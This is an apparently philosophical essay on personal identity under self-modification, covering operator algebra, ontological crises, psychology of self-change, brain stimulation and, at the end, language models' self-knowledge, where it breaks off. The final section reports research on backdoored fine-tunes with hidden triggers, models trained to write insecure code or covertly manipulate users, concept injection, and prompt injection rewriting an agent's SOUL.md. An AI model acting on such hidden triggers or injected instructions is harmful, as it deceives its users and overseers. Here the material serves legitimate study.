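Someone who revises her weights still has to tell her features apart. Perrier asks what happens when a system also changes how it does that. Perrier uses three operators, *U* for updating, *D* for telling parts apart and *R* for self-representation. All three are linear, which means that applying one to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results.

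Perrier calls anything that commutes with the update a supplement, Jacques Derrida's word for something that an operation depends on but that lies outside it. The supplements that could secure identity are projections. A projection keeps one part of a state and discards the rest, so it divides the space of states in two. An update that commutes with a projection maps each part into itself. The projections that keep everything or nothing are trivial.

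Suppose a state consists of two numbers, *x* for how much Vera cares about prisoners and *y* for how much she cares about crime. A projection that keeps only the first number turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, 0).

- A stretch along the axes turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 3*y*). Stretching and then projecting gives (2*x*, 0), and so does projecting and then stretching. The division into two concerns survives, although both concerns have grown.
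- A quarter turn changes (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). Turning and then projecting gives (−*y*, 0), but projecting and then turning gives (0, *x*).

The quarter turn would not preserve any other division either. In two dimensions, a non-trivial projection divides the space into two lines through the origin, and to preserve that division, the update would have to map each line into itself. A quarter turn moves every such line to the one at right angles to it.

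Perrier's main theorem is about what this does to a self-representation. Write [*U*, *D*] for *UD* − *DU*, which is zero when the order makes no difference. These brackets obey a product rule:

[*U*, *XY*] = [*U*, *X*]*Y* + *X*[*U*, *Y*]

Suppose the system builds *R* by adding and multiplying copies of *D* and operators that commute with *U*. By the product rule, [*U*, *R*] is a sum of terms that each contain [*U*, *D*]. For example, if *R* is *D*², then [*U*, *R*] is [*U*, *D*]*D* + *D*[*U*, *D*]. So an update that disturbs the system's distinctions will generally disturb any self-representation that depends on them, which Perrier calls propagation.

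The exception is that the terms can cancel. Suppose a system labels its four parts 1, −1, 2 and −2, and an update swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so that every label changes. If the self-representation uses only the squares of the labels, which are 1, 1, 4 and 4, it stays the same. The system can't distinguish the two parts within each pair, but it can still tell the pairs apart.

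When propagation does occur, the device revises both Vera and the account she has already written of herself. If the successor then writes a fresh account, it won't match the revised one. For a state *s*, the two accounts differ by −[*U*, *R*]*s*.

### How much the algebra proves

These results depend on how one describes the states. Perrier works with real numbers, but if *x* and *y* could be complex, the quarter turn would preserve a non-trivial division. It would also preserve one if the system could face only north, east, south or west and each heading had its own dimension, as Perrier's definitions allow. That division is between the average of the four headings and departures from that average. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which preserves every division even in the original plane, so someone who checked the system only every second step would find all its divisions intact.

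Linearity matters too. A quarter turn never changes *x*² + *y*², which one could treat as the overall strength of Vera's concerns, but no projection picks out this quantity because it isn't linear.

The test can even miss something that never changes. Let *y* now be the number of letters Vera writes each day and *x* the total she has written, so that each day's update turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *y*). Her daily number stays the same. But the update maps only the line where *y* is zero into itself, and a non-trivial projection needs two such lines. By Perrier's definition, Vera would then lack unconditional identity despite her lifelong commitment.

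Perrier applies the argument to superintelligence through what the paper calls maximal adaptivity, the ability to act on every component of oneself. In such a system, no projection stays the same under every possible update. But a system that can change any of its parts may still leave many of them unchanged in a given update, just as the sailors could replace any plank without taking the whole ship apart. Perrier notes that Promptbreeder, a program that rewrites the prompts it uses to generate later prompts, still leaves some part of itself fixed.

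An agent may be fine even when an update disturbs its self-representation. A man who divides his life into work and play may take a job he loves and find that the division no longer makes sense. He is still the same person, even though his old description of himself no longer fits.

The theorems are about operators, so Perrier's claim that identity is always relative to a frame needs the further premise that a system's identity consists in some projection that its operations preserve. Anyone who thinks causal continuity is enough for identity will reject this premise. Perrier also compares strong self-modification to the liar paradox, in which a sentence that calls itself false seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true, and to Derrida's *différance*, his term for the way meaning depends on differences and is always put off to a later context. But the algebra leads only to two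 differing descriptions, not to a contradiction as the liar sentence does, and an agent that has learned something about itself should expect its descriptions to differ.

### Goals in concepts that an agent gives up

An agent can also lose the concepts it used to state its standard, even if it never meant to change the standard. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how this can happen to goals when an agent changes its ontology, which is its model of what exists. In one example, an agent that believes in classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer use its goal to decide which states to prefer. Wanting to preserve the goal doesn't help, because the agent first has to know what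 would count as preserving it.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model into its new one. For each state in the new model, a mapping gives the probabilities that it corresponds to various old states, and the agent values the new state at the average utility of those old states. To find a good mapping, de Blanc pairs it with a second one from the old model to the new and tests how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. For example, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back. The best pair of mappings makes these translated predictions match the direct ones as closely as possible in both directions, for what the agent expects to observe as well as for the effects of its actions.

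He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old inner places. The right end kept a utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0, as most people would expect.

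The mapping is less satisfying if the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places. The second of the five places would then be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The new goal therefore gives value to a partial success, which the agent had never wanted because its old goal was all or nothing.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations stay the same, since the two models would otherwise have nothing in common to compare. In Perrier's terms, these actions and observations act as a supplement. De Blanc leaves open what to do if an agent also replaces its sensors or motors.

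An agent could try to translate its standard of sameness in the same way. Suppose Vera counts only someone loyal to her brother as herself, and her successor's model of people has no concept of loyalty, only records of who helps whom and how often. Translating her standard would mean finding the pattern of help that best predicts what loyalty used to predict. A successor who visited the brother every month out of habit might pass, though Vera would have said she didn't mean habit. Someone also has to decide what makes one translation better than another. De Blanc imagines programmers setting up the translation before they switch the agent on, so the standard for judging translations, at least, comes from outside the agent.

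### Standards from outside

External standards of sameness remain even when an agent rewrites its own. Perrier points out that people identify ordinary software by its source-code history, deployment records and institutional records, and that humans have biological and social continuity. A self-modifying program might delete or forge its records, but it couldn't change which earlier program had produced it.

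A relativist can answer that relying on causal history is also a choice of standard. Outside standards can disagree too. If someone moves a program to a new computer, it is the same program by a standard based on the code's history but not by one based on the machine's. If Parfit's reductionism is right, there may be no further fact about which standard gives the true answer. Identity may therefore be relative to a standard, but that doesn't give the agent control over the standard. An observer can record a program's test for recognising itself as a fact about the program without adopting that test.

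The philosopher Mark Johnston combines both sides. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Surviving Death* (2016), he calls our identities "Protean" and thinks that good people live on in the onward rush of humankind. Yet *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* reports that he considers relativism about identity incoherent. One way to hold both is to say that a person's attitudes help determine a single answer about whether she survives, rather than one answer for each standard.

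But Vera's attitudes exclude her successor, while the successor's attitudes include Vera. A single answer requires a rule about whose attitudes count. Either of them could supply a rule that favors her own answer, but only by assuming that her own view takes priority, so the rule has to come from somewhere else.

Vera can still properly use her own standard to decide, before she switches on the device, whether she would be content to live on as the woman it will produce. She has only her present cares to go by. But her bank needs to know whether the successor owes Vera's debts, and the successor can't cancel a debt by deciding that loyalty was essential to the woman who borrowed the money.

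## What studies of changed people show

An agent who sets her own standard of sameness must know something about how she has changed to tell whether she meets it. Goertzel's view is more demanding because it requires an accurate forecast at every step. Psychologists have tested how well ordinary people forecast and explain changes in themselves. Other researchers have asked patients whether they still feel like themselves after a treatment that altered them, or have asked relatives and strangers similar questions. These studies examine what people know, feel and judge, so they bear on survival only if survival depends on such things.

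### Forecasting ten years ahead

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 described their present personalities in a short questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that, for example, the forecasts of 30-year-olds and the memories of 40-year-olds covered the same decade of life. The older people remembered more change than the younger ones expected. The researchers found the same gap for values, in a study of 2,717 people, and for preferences such as a favourite food or hobby, in a study of 7,130.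 People of all ages seemed to think that they had changed a lot in the past but would change little in the future.

Such forecasts can cost money. In a smaller study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band they had loved ten years ago play next week.

The gap between forecasts and memories might mean only that older people exaggerate how much they have changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two sets of answers scored 0.52. The French participants' present answers scored 0.51 against their memories and 0.65 against their forecasts, which suggests that the memories were about right and the forecasts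 predicted too little change. But Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers hadn't followed anyone over time, and that the American survey used a different personality test.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which the science writer Berreby reported. Suppose a woman thinks each of five preferences has a 30 per cent chance of changing. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she answers "the same" five times. She isn't under any illusion, because she still expects one or two changes and thinks there is an 83 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. They found the same gap, though again only between forecasts and memories.

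### Following the same people

Later researchers compared people's forecasts with what happened to them. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the American survey, in which people had rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. They concluded that most people did not underestimate how much their ratings would change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and concluded the opposite. Among 3,909 people, ratings changed by an average of about 0.15 points more than predicted. Average satisfaction in the country had stayed much the same only because rises in some people's ratings offset falls in others'.

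Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, showed how both conclusions could come from the same data. The 2,390 people in their sample predicted an average change of 0.82 points, regardless of direction, and experienced one of 0.97. But only 36 per cent expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent expected too much. When direction was counted, people in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect too much improvement, and people in their seventies too much decline.

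The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters. A person gives her present rating and her forecast in one sitting and in one mood, but the measured change compares ratings made years apart. If she is gloomy when she makes one of those ratings, the effect of her mood counts as change. This could matter because the average difference is only 0.15 points.

The most informative study for the understanding requirement is *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* by Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), who followed 155 American students for a year and another 203 for the four months around their graduation. Both groups answered questions about their personalities and values at the start and the end. On average, the students underestimated how much they changed, by about 0.7 standard deviations when predicting and 0.5 when remembering.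 This overall pattern didn't appear on the more reliable of the two personality tests, which again suggests that random variation in people's answers accounts for part of it.

The students' clearest mistake was failing to foresee declines. On one test with a scale from 0 to 100, those whose traits declined over the year fell by an average of 12 points, but they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those who improved rose by 13 points and had predicted a rise of almost 8. Sorting people by outcome makes any set of weak forecasts look too cautious, but that doesn't explain why the predictions of those who declined were so much further off. Fewer students predicted a decline than experienced one, and the declines they predicted were smaller than the ones that happened.

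It is unclear how general the illusion is. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) gave a personality test with a seven-point scale to 76 British students and 99 Chinese students in Macau. The British students recalled an average change of 1.75 points over the past ten years and expected 1.05 over the next ten. The Chinese students' figures were nearly equal, at 1.20 and 1.17. Guo and Spina attribute the difference to how distant the past feels, since people who feel close to their past selves tend to remember less change. A study by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, described in *The Psychologist*, also found cultural differences among about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and American adults.

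Expecting stability may sometimes be reasonable. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but didn't expect to become even more so. This is roughly how those traits develop on average, though an individual may not follow the average.

For *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, published in July 2026, Wright, Krämer and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much the average person changes between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated the five main personality traits as more stable than nearly all of 20 other characteristics, including self-esteem and health. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, the traits had changed about as much as many of the other characteristics, and often more. Participants thought extraversion changed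 least of all, yet it fell by 0.78 standard deviations between 15 and 90, the sixth largest shift among 32 measures. It ranked only 25th when the researchers added up every rise and fall along the way, so the participants were less wrong than the first ranking suggests. People who believe that personality is fixed have little reason to watch for changes in their own.

Many of these participants did not foresee how they would change over the decade. It is more reasonable to conclude that survival doesn't require such foresight than that these people did not survive. Goertzel could reply that a mind has to forecast only its next small step, and these studies don't test weekly forecasts. But even over four months, the students who were getting worse made larger mistakes than those who were getting better. If this is also true over a week, a mind's forecasts are most likely to miss the changes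 it would most want to catch.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can be wrong even about what they have just chosen. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three occasions, he used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants pointed out the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Usually they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that these explanations were about as certain and specific as those they gave for their real choices.

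Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They and their colleagues later reported that people would also defend the opposite of a moral opinion they had just given. If that is right, someone who sincerely and fluently explains why she holds a view may be making up the explanation on the spot. Vera's successor in the gradual and not understood case may be doing the same when she confidently gives a false account of her lifelong views.

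But people can accept a swapped answer without adopting it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale. When the researchers later asked for reasons, they misreported three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed the change about 41 per cent of the time. When the researchers admitted the trick and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the false one in only 3 per cent of cases.

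Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice when their choices are swapped and say nothing. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, swapped eight of each person's choices, and measured their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they rarely picked out pictures that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of it. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

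The results were less clear in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in the earlier studies. They reported 60 per cent of the swaps at the time but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest, so they missed about a quarter of all swaps both times. Their pupils still widened at the swapped faces. That suggests their brains registered a mismatch, but it doesn't show that they knew about it in a way they could use.

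Choice blindness is therefore probably rarer than the early experiments suggested, though some people seem to miss a swap. The choices in these experiments were also trivial. Someone who can't tell which of two strangers she preferred a moment ago might still notice at once if she stopped caring about her brother. The experiments give a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of self-knowledge, but little can be inferred from them about how often people misunderstand deep changes in themselves.

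### Patients with electrodes in their brains

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send a current to a chosen part of the brain. Doctors use it mainly to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and are also trying it for depression and other psychiatric disorders. Patients agree to it to relieve their symptoms. If it also alters their character, they are a little like Vera when she gives her device its vague instruction, since they chose the treatment but not all of its effects.

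Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, in "Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease" (2006), interviewed 29 patients before deep brain stimulation surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients could move much better, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 patients with Parkinson's disease for "I Miss Being Me" (2017). *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* explains that Gilbert's team distinguished two forms of estrangement. In deteriorative estrangement, patients feel that they have got worse as people and are powerless to stop it. In restorative estrangement, they feel that the treatment has brought back something central to who they were before the disease. Patients did not choose the change in their character in either form. How they had seen themselves in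 relation to their illness before the operation seemed to affect which form they experienced.

Other patients have felt restored. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), the people with Parkinson's disease who were interviewed tended to say that they had become more themselves. One cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. Some people with severe depression feel that the illness itself takes the self away. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023), a patient awaiting surgery said that depression had "impacted on my ability to be a person".

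Few of the restored patients can have known in any detail how a current in the brain affects mood or character. If this ignorance were enough to break someone's sense of being the same person, they should have felt estranged too. But they understood the change in another way, because they recognised the person they were becoming. A patient who turns impulsive for the first time at sixty has no earlier impulsive self to recognise. So these interviews are evidence that a patient can feel like herself without knowing how her treatment works, but not that she can do so without any grasp of how she has changed.

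Nobody knows how common estrangement is. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a "Threat" to Neurosurgical Patients?* (2017) cites patients who spoke of "a second birth" and others who no longer felt like themselves, but adds that in many cases nobody notices any effect on the patient's personality or self. The paper replied to Müller and colleagues, who had warned that the philosophical debate itself could endanger patients. *Becoming more oneself?* mentions two interview studies of patients with Parkinson's disease or dystonia, a movement disorder, in which no one reported a personality change. Gilbert later co-wrote a paper criticizing what it called the "bubble" of claims about personality change, arguing that few of them rested on first-hand evidence.

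Recent reviews suggest the evidence is still limited. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, from 2025, covers 77 publications on the ethics of these treatments. Of these, 65 are reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 are interview studies, and only 2 contain quantitative data. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, another review from 2025, points out that researchers don't agree on what personality is. Two studies that report different rates of personality change may therefore be measuring different things.

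Researchers can learn what estrangement is like by interviewing patients, but interviews are a poor way to find its cause. The disease keeps progressing after surgery, and doctors usually reduce the patient's other medicines, which can also affect mood. A patient may also have to adjust to being healthier, for example if his wife has looked after him for ten years and he no longer needs her care.

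Patients may also be unaware of a change that others notice. *Becoming more oneself?* summarises a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. Close relatives reported that the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. The relatives could have been wrong, since they may have been watching for trouble. If they were right, the patients had changed without realising it or feeling any break, and feeling like the same person would be weak evidence that one hasn't changed.

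Feeling like a different person is equally weak evidence that one has ceased to exist. A patient who says "I no longer feel like myself" after surgery is comparing his present feelings with his past ones, and on the most natural reading he takes both to be his. If the original patient had ceased to exist, the man who woke up would be a new person with someone else's memories. He would have lost nothing, and it would be strange for him to say that he no longer felt like himself. The patient's distress may still show that he has lost much of what he valued in surviving.

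### What relatives and strangers think

Relatives can sometimes see a change that the patient can't. In "The Essential Moral Self" (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes lead people to say that someone else is no longer the same person. They gave participants in online experiments stories about people who lost various mental capacities, in one case through a brain transplant. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* reports that participants treated moral traits as more important to identity than other mental capacities. Losing one's conscience made someone seem more like a different person than losing one's memory did.

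For "Neurodegeneration and Identity" (2015), Strohminger and Nichols then surveyed 248 relatives of real patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly impairs movement. Relatives were most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person when the patient had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people callous or reckless. Changes in moral traits predicted this feeling best, and memory loss had little effect. "Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced" reported a similar result among people caring for a husband or wife with dementia. Neither memory problems nor depression correlated with how continuous the carers felt the relationship to be, though that isn't quite the same as whether the patient seemed the same person.

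These findings count against the view that the identity form is common sense. Someone with severe memory loss may have no idea how she has changed, yet her family usually still regards her as the same person. The families' judgments also conflict with a direct-memory account of identity, like the one readers often find in Locke.

The direction of the change also matters. Kevin Tobia's "Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect" (2015) is named after a nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull, and whose friends said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia told some participants that a man called Phineas had been kind and became cruel after his accident, and told others the reverse. Participants were more likely to think the man was a different person if he had got worse. Molouki and colleagues cite a related finding by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe,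 that people connect improvements in someone, but not declines, with that person's "true self", as if a man who becomes kind were showing who he already was.

This asymmetry can't be right about numerical identity. Suppose a kind man becomes cruel after an accident and recovers his old character ten years later. If getting worse ended the first man's existence but getting better ended nobody's, the recovered man would be the cruel man and not the original, despite having the original's body, memories and character. More plausibly, many participants used "the same person" in its everyday sense, to mean someone whose character we recognise. Parfit's distinction between numerical and qualitative identity is hard to draw in a questionnaire. *The moral self and moral duties* tried to avoid this problem by asking what people would still owe to someone who had changed. It argues that similarity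 alone doesn't explain the answers, but accepts that its design can't fully separate similarity from identity.

Even a perfectly clear survey would show only what people believe, and most people could be wrong about what it takes to survive. Their beliefs still matter, because they affect whether a wife keeps visiting, or whether a court holds an old man to a promise he made before he fell ill. They are also some evidence about what the word "person" means. But it isn't credible that Vera's survival depends on whether strangers like her successor.

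### Separating lost understanding from change for the worse

The four cases of Vera keep the end state the same and vary what she understands. Researchers need to separate these two factors, but studies of real patients don't, because the two usually change together. Frontotemporal dementia can make someone callous, but *Authenticity and brain health* notes that people with the form that mainly affects behaviour also lack insight into how their personality has changed. Relatives who say that such a patient is a different person might be reacting to his cruelty or to his inability to see it. Similarly, patients who feel restored by brain stimulation have both improved and become someone they recognise.

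A better study would recruit people who are about to start brain stimulation. Before the operation, patients and their relatives would describe the patient's character and values, and patients would say which changes they'd welcome and which they'd hate. The researchers would then randomly assign patients to two groups. Both would get the usual information, but the second group would also get a personal forecast and a monthly account of how they were changing, based on tests and their relatives' observations. The first group would have equally long monthly conversations about something else, so that attention alone couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

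After a year, the researchers would check whether the accounts had worked by asking patients how they had changed and comparing their answers with the records. They would separately ask whether patients felt like themselves, thought they were the same person, and regarded the change as their own doing. With about 64 patients in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. That is several times as many patients as Schüpbach or Gilbert interviewed. Comparing the effect of the accounts in patients who got better and patients who got worse would require even more.

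If a lack of understanding causes estrangement, the patients who read the accounts should feel less estranged than those who didn't, even when they have changed for the worse by the standards they set down beforehand. If changing for the worse causes it, the accounts shouldn't help those patients, and might upset them by showing them what they have lost. No one could ethically assign patients to get worse, so the comparison between good and bad changes would be less reliable than the comparison between readers and non-readers.

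Researchers could run a simpler version with strangers by adding a detail to Tobia's story. In each condition, half the participants would read that Phineas could explain exactly how the accident had changed him, and the other half that he had no idea he had changed. This would show whether Phineas's understanding of his change affects public judgement when the direction of the change is fixed, but not what patients feel.

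The accounts might not change the patients' sense of being the same person, but might make them more willing to call the new character their own work, particularly if they could adjust the current or stop the treatment. We would expect roughly this result if people think understanding is necessary for agency but not for survival.

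## What language models know about their own changes

Researchers can alter a copy of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in a known way, then ask it about itself and check the answer. It would be unethical to change a patient's character just to see whether she noticed. Fluent answers didn't prove self-knowledge in the choice blindness experiments, and they don't prove it here either, because a model has learned from human writing how people talk about themselves.

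### Who makes the changes

A language model's lasting abilities and habits depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training it on text. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to give it a new skill or manner. They decide on the change and carry it out, so the model is less like Vera than like a patient whose doctor alters her without telling her.

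In this field, an agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks. Some agents can edit what they will later read about themselves. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) describes a framework called OpenClaw, in which SOUL.md describes the agent's character and MEMORY.md summarises its history. The agent loads both files at startup and can rewrite them. It often compresses MEMORY.md because a long file takes up space it needs for its work. An attacker may also get the agent to rewrite SOUL.md by hiding instructions in something it reads.

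According to Holly Lewis, by mid-2026 agent frameworks routinely scheduled sessions for agents to decide what to remember. Some research systems went further. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, Yang (2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of versions that do well on tests, whereas Schmidhuber's design would have required a proof. But in May 2026, *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) described agents changing their own weights as not yet common.

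### Describing a trained habit

In "Tell Me About Yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways and found that the models could describe the behaviour without having been trained to do so. In "Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs" (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three set-ups with openly available models. One model learned to prefer gambles, for example choosing an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned a game in which it gets a person to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself or revealing that it is playing.

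The researchers then asked the models about themselves. The gambling model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, and the game-playing model had to pick from a list of ten words the one it wanted the user to say. The gambling model's answers matched its training every time. Answers matched training 85 per cent of the time for the model that wrote insecure code, 66 per cent for the one trained on "ring" and 56 per cent for the one trained on "spring".

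Bozoukov and colleagues produced these results with a very small change to each model. They altered one grid of weights in one layer, using a change built from only two lists of numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, such a change has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. They could get much the same answers without changing any weights, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing text.

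This suggests a mundane explanation. A model pushed towards the idea of risk may both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Similarly, a woman with a song stuck in her head may hum it all day and name it as her favourite without having thought about her taste in music, and her answer could still be correct.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the pushes for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When they used the push for one habit in place of the push for the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers fitted the other habit. They suggest that the models may be adopting separate self-aware "personas" and may have no unified awareness of themselves. But the low figures partly reflect accuracy, because a model pushed only towards gambling hasn't learned to write insecure code and would be wrong to say it had.

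In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier found evidence that a model has some information about itself that others lack. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict them from the same records of their behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

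### Teaching a model to describe its changes

Asking a model about a change works much less well when the change shows only in certain circumstances. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small changes to a model's weights, each of which gave it a different hidden topic. After one change, for example, the model brought American basketball into its answer only when the user's message began with a code starting with 432. Goel and colleagues asked the altered models what topic they had been trained on, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. The average score for a model called Qwen3-4B was 1.21, barely above the minimum.

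They then trained a small addition to the weights to make an altered model describe its change. They used 4,660 of the changes as training examples, with the right answers, and kept the other 100 for the test. The average score rose to 4.76. It was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character somewhere in the message, a kind of trigger that the training examples did not include.

A model with this addition could name its topic, but Goel and colleagues couldn't get it to name the trigger. They trained another version of the addition to report the trigger code, and it got none of the 100 test codes right in any of the five models. They suggest that triggers may be harder to report in principle. A program can check a password by scrambling what the user types and comparing the result with a stored scramble. Anyone who reads the program can see what it does after a correct password,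 but can't easily work out the password.

The skill also did not transfer between tasks. Goel and colleagues trained a second addition on models that had learned from invented news stories, and its summaries of the news scored 4.22 on average. When they tried each addition on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about as low as when they had simply asked the models.

Whether this is self-report is debatable. The addition is a further change to the weights, so the model that gives the description is not quite the one it describes. It also can't compare itself with the original, because it has no access to the original when it answers. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the addition works by reading the altered weights or the activations those weights produce. In either case, the model has learned to match kinds of change with descriptions that people wrote.

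### Noticing a planted thought

A model can describe itself correctly by repeating a fact from its training or by drawing a conclusion from what it has just written. To exclude both, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a description as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This dependence must run inside the model, not through its earlier output. The model must also have registered the state as its own before putting it into words. If someone stimulates a model in a way that makes it more likely to say "love", and it replies that it is thinking about love, the stimulation may have produced the word without the model registering any such state.

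Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the injection strength and layer that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the word in about 20 per cent of trials. It noticed the injection before it had written the word, so it couldn't have learned about the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, the public versions of the models never claimed to notice one.

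The injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions that it would normally answer with no, which suggests that they weren't just making it more likely to say yes to anything. But the result depended heavily on the explanation he gave beforehand. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected word. Some failures were obvious, such as one answer after he injected "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

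Detecting a change is different from identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, scores the two separately. The title of another follow-up, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), suggests that models may detect a change without identifying it. One of Lindsey's results also suggests this. When he injected random patterns at high strength, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no visible pattern. He suspects that the model detected something and made up the words. If the same happens with lasting changes, a model could correctly report that it had changed but give a false account of how.

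Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model recognises its own acts. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's answer and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the idea of bread into the model's activations from just before the word, the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. The model apparently used traces of what it had been about to say to decide whether the word was its own. This method is sensible, but it gave the wrong answer in the second case, because Lindsey had inserted the word both times. An agent could therefore mistake someone else's change for its own act if that person also planted the trace of an intention to make it.

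These injections were artificial and lasted only for a conversation, so they show little about whether a model would notice a permanent change to its weights. Lindsey did the work before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may be better or worse at noticing injections.

### Restoring a self-description

An agent that keeps a written description of itself seems to have an easier task, because it can consult the description. Tallam tested whether such a description remains a good guide after the agent has stored memories. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original self-description included instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while an edited version included instructions to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats. While the edited version was in place, simulated users repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers,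 and the agent's software selected which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memories.

The agent gave advice on five tasks in each of four conditions. They concerned a rushed security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vague contract and a barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The average scores were as follows:

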